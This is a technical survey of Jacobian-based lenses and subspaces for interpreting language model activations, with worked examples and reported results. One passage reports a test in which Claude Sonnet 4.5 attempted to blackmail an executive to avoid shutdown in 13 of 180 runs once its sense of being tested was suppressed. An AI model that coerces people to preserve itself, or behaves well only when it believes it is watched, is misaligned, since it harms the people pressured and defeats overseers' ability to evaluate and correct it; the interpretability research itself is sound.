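Averaging Jacobians over many prompts produces a single matrix that researchers can reuse. They first did this for one factual relation at a time, and later for all the outputs a model might produce.

### One matrix per relation

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and let $o = F(s)$ be the later activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). If $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at the $i$-th of a few example subjects $s_i$, then

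$$W = \frac1n\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac1n\sum_i \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right),$$

and the approximation for a new subject is $o \approx Ws + b$. This worked well for some relations. For many others the model knew the answers, but the linear map did not reproduce them.

Chanin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran the map backwards to get a direction in the space of subjects for a concept such as "plays the trumpet". A plain inverse of $W$ would be a poor choice, because it divides by the gains and so magnifies the directions that matter least. In the three-axis example, with gains of 0.1, 3 and 4, inverting an output with equal parts on all three axes gives $(10,\ 0.33,\ 0.25)$, which is within 3 degrees of the axis with almost no effect. They therefore inverted a low-rank version of $W$ that keeps only its $r$ largest gains:

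$$W_r^\dagger = V_r\Sigma_r^{-1}U_r^\top .$$

With $r=2$, the example gives $(0,\ 0.33,\ 0.25)$. Chanin and colleagues reported that their directions classified subjects better than standard probes. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, while the inverted Jacobian is based on how the model itself gets from subject to object. The resulting directions can only be as good as the linear approximation, which fails for many relations.

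The Jacobian lens maps an output direction back to the input by multiplying by the transpose instead of the inverse. The inverse gives the smallest input change that produces a given output, while the transpose gives the direction in which an input change of fixed size most increases the score $o^\top y$. In the example, the transpose gives $(0.1,\ 3,\ 4)$, which favours the high-gain axes without any truncation.

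### The averaged Jacobian and its readout

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. (The paper's wider claim, as its title indicates, is that the representations it finds work like the global workspace of a well-known theory of consciousness.) For each layer $\ell$ they computed

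$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final residual stream at position $t' \ge t$. The average is over $t$, $t'$ and 1,000 prompts of pretraining-like text. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the official code sums over $t'$ instead of averaging. For prompts of equal length, the result is the average over all pairs of positions times a constant, which the normalisation in the readout removes.

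A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with how it uses the concept in that context. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency. Ostrow and colleagues' theory of the lens adds that, among directions with consistent effects, averaging favours those along which a small perturbation grows on its way to the output.

To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and treats the result as if it were the final residual stream:

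$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top of the sorted list describes the activation. Each token $w$ also has a J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$, or equivalently

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w ,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector (with the gains of the final normalisation included). The token's score before the softmax is $v_w^\top h_\ell$ divided by a number that is the same for all tokens, so the ranking depends only on these inner products.

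Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. The top entry in the lens readout was first 21, then 42 about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mostly showed the next token.

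### Why J-space is not a subspace

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors overlap. Suppose two tokens have unit J-lens vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, 60 degrees apart, and the activation is $2v_1$. The second token still scores 1, half as much as the first, although no multiple of $v_2$ was added to the activation. A list of top-scoring tokens can therefore be full of near-synonyms.

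For a less redundant inventory, Gurnee and colleagues look for a sparse decomposition $h \approx \sum_w a_w v_w$, in which no coefficient is negative and at most $k$ are above zero. They use gradient pursuit, a greedy method that works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the remainder $r = h$ and no vectors selected.
2. Select the J-lens vector with the largest inner product with $r$.
3. Take a gradient step in the coefficients of all selected vectors to shrink the squared length of the remainder, keeping the coefficients nonnegative.
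4. Recompute $r$ and return to step 2, until there are $k$ vectors.

In the example, this selects $v_1$ with a coefficient of 2 and leaves no residual. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors typically improved the reconstruction more than random vectors did.

J-space is the set of all points that such sparse combinations can reach. With $k=1$ in the two-token example, it consists of two rays from the origin, one along $v_1$ and one along $v_2$. This is not a subspace, because a subspace containing $v_1$ and $v_2$ would also contain $-v_1$ and $v_1+v_2$. For larger $k$, each choice of $k$ tokens gives a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones. J-space therefore has no projection matrix $P$, and the retention and leakage tests described at the start don't directly apply to it. Using the span of all the token vectors instead wouldn't help, because in the middle layers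 they span most of the residual stream.

A concept can also score high in the readout without belonging to the sparse decomposition. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's readout and its coefficient in the decomposition. The coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations.

An interpreter who wants a subspace can still build one from selected tokens. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, did this for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. For each kind, they averaged the J-lens vectors of words that express it, subtracted the average for words that express certainty, and scaled the result to unit length. With the four directions as the columns of $B$, the matrix

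$$U = B\,(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$$

has orthonormal columns that span the same subspace. This step moves the directions apart. If there were only two, 60 degrees apart, each would end up 15 degrees from where it started, so the basis vectors represent the categories less exactly than the subspace does.

Pushing activations along these basis vectors made models hesitate even on simple questions, which is evidence that the vectors play a causal role. Braun and colleagues report that their uncertainty score beat established methods on four benchmarks with three reasoning models. But the score multiplies alignment with the subspace by the average entropy of the model's predictions, so it doesn't measure the subspace alone.

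### Swapping one concept for another

J-lens vectors can be used to steer a model by adding $\alpha v_w$ to its activations. Gurnee and colleagues more often swapped two concepts. They put the two J-lens vectors in a matrix $V = [v_s\ v_t]$, read the activation's coordinates $c$ along them, exchanged the two numbers, and wrote the result back:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right),$$

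where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the entries. For $h = 2v_1$, the coordinates are $(2,0)$ and the swap gives $2v_2$. Using inner products as coordinates would have given $(2,1)$ and left some of the first concept in place. Everything orthogonal to both vectors stays as it was.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the prompt about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, the swap made the matching new answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

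Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the swap doesn't change the answer directly, as it might if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

They also applied the same swap to prompts that ask different things about one subject. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because the model handles small numbers in some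 other way or because the J-lens vectors for number words miss the directions it uses.

### A small share of the variance with most of the effect

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change the output, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance (its squared length).

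They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, scaling all the perturbations to the same size. In a second experiment, they took vectors for the unstated step in 90 two-step prompts and split each into a J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder.

| What they swapped | Naming task: new item reaches top five | Two-step task: answer changes to match |
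|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The two-step result is harder to explain that way, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. In the two-step case, the remainder had a noticeable effect of its own, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept later layers from writing the new concept back into J-space.

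This is a strong reason not to use explained variance to decide which part of a concept vector matters. A summary that kept the remainder and discarded the J-space part would preserve about 93% of the variance but lose nearly all the effect on naming. PCA would not necessarily rank the J-lens directions last, though, because it ranks single directions by their variance across many activations, while the 93% is the share that a group of directions holds in one concept vector. If the remainder were spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, each would hold about 0.02% of that vector's variance, while the 16 J-lens vectors would hold an average of about 0.4% each.

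The share of variance also depends on the coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that $h$ can be replaced by $Mh$, for any invertible matrix $M$, if the later layers undo the change. The model then computes the same function, and $v_w$ becomes $M^{-\top}v_w$. Any given push has the same effect as before, but the angles between J-lens vectors and the shares of variance generally change unless $M$ is a rotation, possibly with a uniform rescaling. For example, if a concept vector is $(1,4)$ and its J-space part is $(1,0)$, the part's share is $1/17$, or 5.9%. Stretching the first axis fourfold raises the share to 50% without changing what the model does. Variance is therefore a poor guide to causal effect, although a real transformer's coordinates aren't completely arbitrary, because its normalisation steps use ordinary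 lengths.

The J-space part matters for some uses of a concept and not for others. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They found the same pattern across eight passages. These two J-lens vectors therefore don't capture whatever the model uses to keep writing Spanish.

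### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens is related to two earlier methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate residual stream, which amounts to setting $J_\ell = I$. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the stream, but worsens at earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a linear map with a bias for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

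Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers and diverged earlier, where the J-lens remained readable. They also say the logit lens is quite useful in practice and shows much of the same structure. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts on which each lens detected suppressed words in another model, Minerva-7B. The J-lens did better at every depth, but only by two to four prompts. It led 14 to 12 in the first 35% of the layers and 25 to 21 between 61% and 94%, so its lead wasn't largest in the early layers, where the logit lens should do worst.

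Murphy and Brostow offer a different kind of evidence that $J_\ell$ adds something to the unembedding. They measured how similarly language models from different families arrange 1,456 words, using a score that equals 1 when the arrangements are identical up to scale. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64. J-lens vectors scored 0.78 in late layers, where $J_\ell$ pulls the unembedding back through only a few layers, but 0.50 in the first layer, where it pulls the unembedding back through the whole network.

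The tuned lens has a different weakness. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip ahead to the answer. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one coordinate $x$ of the activation is $+1$ when the activation represents a spider and $-1$ when it doesn't. Later layers copy $x$ to a "spider" output and also compute an "eight" output

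$$f(x) = \frac{3x - x^3}{2}.$$

At $x=\pm1$ this equals $x$, so a regression fitted to the data predicts both outputs equally well from $x$, with a slope of 1 for each. But the derivative, $3(1-x^2)/2$, is zero at both points, so the averaged Jacobian maps $x$ to "spider" and not to "eight". A map trained to predict the final output will include anything the later layers reliably compute from the activation, while a derivative includes only what changes when the activation changes slightly. Slopes in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so the averaged Jacobian will separate the two outputs less cleanly.

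### When the averaged Jacobian is a regression

The two kinds of map coincide if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive this by treating the output as a function $y = f(h)$ of one activation. If $h$ has mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $C$, the least-squares slope for predicting $y$ from $h$ is

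$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,C^{-1}.$$

Let $p(h)$ be the probability density of the activations. Integration by parts turns the average derivative of output $i$ with respect to coordinate $j$ into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh = -\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh ,$$

provided that $f_i\,p$ vanishes far from the origin. For a Gaussian density, the gradient of $p$ is $-C^{-1}(h-\mu)\,p$. Substituting it gives

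$$\mathbb{E}[J_f] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\right]C^{-1} = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,C^{-1} = W^* .$$

This is a cross-covariance multiplied by the inverse covariance. The subspaces for in-context tasks were computed without that multiplication. In the Gaussian case, one could in principle estimate the averaged Jacobian from forward passes alone.

For the function $f$ from the spider example, whether the average derivative equals the regression slope depends on the distribution of $x$. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $3(1-1)/2 = 0$ and the regression slope is $(3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}[x^4])/2 = (3-3)/2 = 0$. If $x$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its mean and variance are the same as before, but the average derivative is 0 and the slope is 1.

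In general the gap is

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f])\,r(h)^\top\right], \qquad r(h) = \nabla\log p(h) + C^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $r$ is zero everywhere only for a Gaussian. If $f$ is linear there is no gap whatever the distribution. It takes both a nonlinear network and non-Gaussian activations to produce one, and a model that stores concepts as features that are mostly absent has both. The tuned lens's habit of skipping ahead is itself a sign that the gap matters in practice.

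The derivation also leaves out activations at other positions, which affect the final residual stream and are correlated with $h$. The J-lens differentiates with these activations held fixed, while the slope of a regression on $h$ alone includes the effects of whatever varies with $h$. Suppose the output is $y = h + c$, where $c$ comes from another position, both $h$ and $c$ have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The Jacobian with respect to $h$ is 1, but the regression slope is 1.8, even though everything is linear and Gaussian. The equality is therefore best seen as a statement about an idealised layer.

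In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations both shrank towards the output. They suggest that this explains why early readouts fail. The trend is plausible, but their total adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between two slopes, which are in different units. Writing $\bar J$ for the averaged Jacobian, with the best constant term added, the expected squared error is

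$$\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left[(W^*-\bar J)\,C\,(W^*-\bar J)^\top\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2$ is the error of the regression itself. An error in the slope therefore costs more along directions in which the activations vary more.

### How much comes from later tokens

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as the current one. For example, the next word after "Miles Davis" is rarely "trumpet", but "trumpet" may well follow soon. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version that counts only the current position and report that their qualitative results still hold. However, that version was only slightly better than the logit lens on their evaluations, so later tokens account for most of the measured gain. The coordinate correction, which they present as the principled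 reason for the lens, seems to contribute less.

Yan and colleagues found more mixed results in Qwen3-8B. Their score is the number of combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens. They built each version of the lens from the same 200 examples but averaged over different pairs of positions $(t,t')$.

| Pairs included | Average over six tasks | Two-step questions |
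|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Current position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| The 20% with the largest Jacobians | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| The 1% with the largest Jacobians | 16.5 | 13.3 |

On two-step questions, using only later positions worked as well as using all pairs, but averaged over all six tasks, using only the current position worked better than using only later ones. The table has no score for the logit lens, so it can't show how much of the gain over the logit lens comes from the current position and how much from later positions.

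The fourth row also suggests that many pairs of positions add mostly noise, since dropping four fifths of the pairs raised the average score by 18%, although it didn't help on two-step questions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) restricts the averaging further. It groups each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights.

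### Noise, false positives and the R-lens

Gurnee and colleagues say they can't interpret the top tokens at some layers and positions. They don't know whether this comes from noise in the average, from concepts without a one-token name, or from content they failed to recognise.

The opposite error is to see meaning in tokens that appear by chance. A 100-token prompt read at 25 layers gives 2,500 lists of words, and someone looking for a suspicious word will often find one. As a partial check, they asked models to think about a given concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the concept reached the top of any list. Without the instruction, it almost never did. So the lens rarely produces a concept chosen in advance without a reason, but the test doesn't cover words an investigator picks after reading the lists.

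Interventions raise a related worry, because removing a word's J-lens vector also makes the model less likely to write that word. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it tried to in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had suppressed the behaviour. But the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test also fell from 71% to 3%, and being unable to write this down may itself change how a model reasons.

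Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, tried to reduce the noise in early layers, which they suspected comes from errors that build up as the derivative passes back through many layers. Their method treats normalisation and activation functions as the detached Jacobian does, but keeps the ordinary derivative for attention and averages the result over prompts. Where a gated MLP multiplies two branches, it also halves each branch's derivative to prevent double counting. For a product $ab$, each input times its ordinary derivative gives $ab$, so without the halving the two contributions would sum to $2ab$, twice the output.

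Blank and colleagues found no advantage for the R-lens on the smallest model of either architecture they tested, but it did better on all the others, most of all on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. They conclude that early layers do contain content that can be put into words.

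An early "Japan" might reflect only an association with the word "sushi", before the model has used it to answer the question. Deleting directions gives better evidence. On 30 two-step questions, deleting the intermediate concept's R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than deleting its J-lens direction on nearly all the models. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions when directions were deleted only in the first half of the layers. The results don't include how much of the activation each deletion removed, so the R-lens directions may have had a larger effect partly because the activations extended further along them.

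### Concepts of more than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single direction for "black hole" or "prompt injection". A reader has to notice "prompt" and "injection" in the lens's list of tokens and put them together. Adding the two tokens' vectors isn't enough, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes two extensions by Gurnee and colleagues. One needs a list of concepts prepared in advance, and the other requires training additional models. The paper's own method, Concept Lens, needs neither and works in three steps.

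1. Take high-ranking tokens from the lens as possible first tokens, and have the model complete each into a phrase, given the original prompt.
2. Put each candidate phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it, and record activations over an unrelated sentence that follows. Subtract the background and take a weighted average to get a vector for the phrase.
3. Carry this vector to the layer of interest and compare its effect, as the lens predicts it, with that of the original activation.

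If $e$ is the effect that the lens predicts for the phrase, the third step looks for the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\|J_\ell v - e\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2 .$$

This is a softer version of the low-rank inverse used for relations, because it gradually shrinks the effect along low-gain directions instead of cutting them off at a chosen rank. It keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the effect along each left singular vector of $J_\ell$, where $\sigma$ is the gain. With $\lambda = 1$ and gains of 4, 3 and 0.1, it keeps 94%, 90% and 1%.

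To test whether the vectors represent whole concepts, Gong and colleagues split one-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and built a vector from the pieces. In five models, the original word's J-lens vector was the closest of 500 candidates to this new vector 98.0–99.8% of the time. When they instead averaged the vectors of the two pieces, the rate was at most 66.8%.

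They then tested 2,400 prompts that refer indirectly to an unstated multi-token concept. Concept Lens ranked the concept in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of prompts when built on the J-lens, and for 54.5% when built on the R-lens. The version with a prepared list did so for 21.7%. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for at least 80.2% of prompts in every model, so most failures occurred because the phrase was not among the proposed candidates. The top-ten rate doesn't show how often wrong but plausible phrases rank as high, but swapping the vectors did move the models' answers towards those for the replacement concept.

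## Singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian

The J-lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction, and the J-space built from those directions is not a subspace. In October 2026, Noroozi and colleagues used the same averaged Jacobian without the vocabulary. They took its SVD and kept the right singular vectors with the largest singular values. These vectors span a linear subspace, which has an ordinary projection matrix.

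### Live and quiet subspaces

Let $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ be the averaged Jacobian from one layer to the final layer, with its gains in decreasing order, and let $V_{\text{live}}$ hold the top $r$ columns of $V$. These columns span the live subspace, and everything orthogonal to them is the quiet subspace. The projection

$$h_{\text{live}} = V_{\text{live}}V_{\text{live}}^\top h$$

keeps the live part of an activation and discards the rest. The names are relative, because quiet directions have lower average gain but not zero gain. The user chooses $r$, and in most experiments Noroozi and colleagues kept 1,536 of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

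They call this the live J-space, but it is much larger than J-space as first defined. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space part of an activation, made of at most about 25 J-lens vectors, never held more than 10% of the variance. Even a random 1,536-dimensional subspace contains two thirds of an activation's squared length on average, so findings about J-space don't necessarily apply to the live J-space.

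There is an exact relation between the J-lens vectors and the singular vectors, which Ostrow and colleagues point out. If token $w$ has unembedding vector $u_w$, its J-lens vector is

$$v_w = J^\top u_w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top u_w)\,v_i ,$$

where $u_i$, $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the singular vectors and gains of $J$. Each J-lens vector is thus a mixture of right singular vectors, weighted towards those with high gain.

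### What averaging cancels

A direction can be quiet because pushing along it has little effect, or because its effects differ between contexts and cancel in the average. Ostrow and colleagues separate these cases by writing the gain along a unit vector $v$ as a product:

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the response to a push along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging over later token positions within each context, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The first right singular vector maximises the product of all three quantities, and each later one maximises it among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones.

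Suppose a push along direction A moves the output by $+5$ in half of contexts and by $-4$ in the other half. The average size of the effect is 4.5, but the average effect is 0.5, so the context coherence is 0.11. A push along direction B moves the output by 1 in every context. The averaged Jacobian ranks B above A, although A has a much larger effect in each context.

Averaging over contexts can shrink effects that point in different directions, even if they aren't opposites. If a push produces a response of length 1 in each of $N$ contexts, and the responses are all orthogonal to each other, their average has length $1/\sqrt N$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 contexts.

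Effects that vary across positions tend to cancel in the average. A document's topic tends to affect many later tokens in the same way, while a word's part of speech affects different tokens differently, so a live subspace should favour topics over syntax. Ostrow and colleagues propose averaging with weights that oscillate from position to position to pick out faster-changing information, and this worked in their toy models.

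They also compared average and individual Jacobians in four language models, including Gemma-2-2B. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, on texts including Wikipedia articles, code and recipes. The mean Jacobian's gains and leading singular subspaces both differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians. The two-dimensional plots showing this don't measure how much an interpreter would lose by using the average. But they suggest that the live subspace can't be treated as the set of directions to which the model is sensitive on a typical prompt.

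### Probing the projected activations

Noroozi and colleagues tested whether $h_{\text{live}}$ still contains human-labelled concepts. They used layers 12 and 20 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and set $r$ to 768, 1,152, 1,536 and 1,792.

SAEBench is a benchmark of 36 yes-or-no classification tasks drawn from eight datasets, including biographies, product reviews, news and code. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The test is sparse probing, which averages the activations over a text's tokens, selects the 1 to 32 coordinates whose means differ most between the two classes, and trains a logistic regression on only those coordinates. The projected activations beat the full ones at both layers and for every $r$. On SAE Probes, a benchmark of 113 datasets, the projected activations did about as well as the full ones at layer 12 and slightly better at layer 20. Noroozi and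 colleagues present these results only as curves, without stating the margins.

A projection can't add information, so the gain must come from making information easier to read from a few coordinates. For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation is

$$h = s\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} + q\,\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2},$$

where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and $q$ is unrelated Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 10. A probe on one coordinate sees $s+q$, up to scale, and is right only 54% of the time. Projecting onto $(1,1)$ removes $q$, and either coordinate then gives the class perfectly. A probe with both coordinates would have been perfect from the start, since their sum cancels $q$.

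In this example, the projection helps because it removes a high-variance direction, and the gains don't contribute. That could also be true of Gemma. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found that GPT-2's highest-variance directions have little effect on its output. If Gemma is similar, its quiet subspace may contain high-variance directions that would otherwise overwhelm the probe. Deleting the top few principal components might then work as well as the projection.

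Noroozi and colleagues did not report a comparison with a random or PCA subspace of equal size. A random projection probably wouldn't improve sparse probing, since it mixes coordinates arbitrarily, so the improvement is some evidence that the live subspace is special. A projection chosen from the covariance is a more serious alternative. Testing one requires an eigendecomposition and a rerun of the same probes, which takes little compute compared with computing the Jacobian.

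### Predicting text from the live part

Probes test what information remains, but not whether the model can use the projected activation. Noroozi and colleagues therefore replaced $h$ with $h_{\text{live}}$ while the model ran and measured the effect on its prediction loss. They report the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when they set the activation to zero and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model. With $r = 1{,}536$, the projection recovered 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20.

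Even a high percentage can leave the model much worse than normal, because the baseline is setting the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. If zeroing the stream raised the loss from 2.5 to 12.5 (invented numbers), recovering 92% of that increase would still leave the loss 0.8 above normal, which more than doubles perplexity. The quiet third of the space therefore contains information that the model's predictions depend on.

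The experimenters also trained SAEs on both the full and the projected activations. The table gives the share of loss recovered when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, for SAEs that use 40 or 80 dictionary directions per token.

| Layer | Projection, no SAE | SAE on full activations | SAE on live part | SAE on live part, plus exact quiet part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 98–99% | 93–94% | 99% |
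| 20 | 92% | 97–98% | 89–90% | 99% |

An SAE that used only 40 directions per token recovered more than projection onto a fixed subspace of 1,536 dimensions. The SAE can use different directions for each token, while the projection always discards the same ones. When the SAE was applied to the live part, most of the loss came from the projection, and restoring the exact quiet part raised recovery to 99%.

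### Training an SAE on the live part

Noroozi and colleagues used the projection to help SAEs find more meaningful directions, and combined it with a new design, the matched filter SAE. This SAE applies a learned linear map and offset to the activation, compares the result with a dictionary of unit vectors, and keeps the $k$ largest positive matches. It then adds up the same unit vectors to form a reconstruction, and another learned map returns this to activation space. An ordinary SAE can use different directions to detect and reconstruct a feature, but in a matched filter SAE these directions differ only by maps that all features share.

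On SAEBench, with dictionaries of 16,384 directions, this SAE beat the available alternatives at both layers, whether trained on full or projected activations. The two versions performed similarly except at layer 12 with $k=80$, where the projected version did consistently better. On SAE Probes, the new SAEs only slightly beat the alternatives, and the full and projected versions were again similar. With dictionaries of 32,768 directions and $k=40$, the existing Matryoshka design matched them on SAE Probes at layer 12 and beat them at layer 20. Some of the alternatives had different training data and more of it, so these comparisons of designs are approximate. In GPT-2 Small, the new SAEs also did better on SAEBench, but their gains on SAE Probes were small.

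The projection may add little because the new SAE can already learn something similar. Its input map can shrink directions that interfere with matching, and its output map can stretch them back. Removing the two maps significantly lowered probing accuracy on both the full and the projected activations.

The projection reduced the share of dictionary directions that went unused. In dictionaries trained on the live part, 81–99% of directions were active on at least one test token, compared with 62–89% in those trained on full activations. However, the probing results suggest that the extra active directions added little for these tasks.

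### Whether individual singular vectors are concepts

None of these experiments tests individual singular vectors. If $R$ is any $r \times r$ rotation, then

$$(V_{\text{live}}R)(V_{\text{live}}R)^\top = V_{\text{live}}V_{\text{live}}^\top ,$$

so replacing the singular vectors with any other orthonormal basis of the live subspace gives the same projected activation. The probes also read $h_{\text{live}}$ along the residual stream's original axes, not along the singular vectors. Every result would therefore be identical if each $v_i$ were a meaningless mixture of concepts.

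The results don't identify a concept subspace either. The live subspace has 1,536 dimensions and holds information about biographies, programming languages and product reviews, so it is better described as a region to search for concepts, like the principal subspace of attention outputs that Wang and colleagues used to initialize their SAEs. Accuracy also hardly depended on $r$, which suggests that no particular boundary separates meaningful directions from meaningless ones.

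Experiments on toy models come closest to testing single singular vectors. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three independent hidden variables. In two of their experiments, each variable moved around a ring of eight positions. About a fifth of the tokens revealed all three positions, and the model had to infer them from earlier tokens the rest of the time. The variables differed in persistence or speed, which should give them different gains in the averaged Jacobian.

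When the variables differed in persistence, the singular vectors aligned with them in the predicted order in every training run. When the variables differed in speed, this happened in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. A third experiment varied how consistently the tokens revealed two-valued variables. Its results were noisier, and several singular vectors aligned with other information, such as whether the current token revealed anything.

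Averaged-Jacobian singular vectors can recover the variables behind a text without labels, at least under favourable conditions. The model had 128 dimensions for three variables, so superposition was unnecessary, and the experimenters had deliberately made the gains different. Even then, the natural unit was often a plane rather than a single vector, because a position on a ring takes two coordinates, a sine and a cosine. In the theory these have equal gain, so the SVD determines the plane but not the two vectors within it.

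### Eigenvectors and singular vectors of a Jacobian

A Jacobian between two points in the residual stream is a square matrix, so it has eigenvectors as well as singular vectors. An eigenvector $x$ satisfies $Jx = \lambda x$, which means that $J$ returns a multiple of the same vector. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors are also singular vectors, because the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. For a Jacobian, the two usually differ. Take

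$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

a 90-degree rotation combined with stretching. A push along axis 2 comes out along axis 1 with a gain of 4 and its sign reversed, and a push along axis 1 comes out along axis 2 with a gain of 1. The right singular vectors are therefore the two axes. But no real direction comes out parallel to itself, so the eigenvalues are the complex pair $\pm 2i$. Their size, 2, matches neither gain. It is the average growth per step if the same matrix acts repeatedly: two applications multiply every vector by $-4$.

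If the $-4$ were $-1$, the matrix would be a rotation with both gains equal to 1. The identity matrix has the same gains, so we can't tell the two apart from the gains alone.

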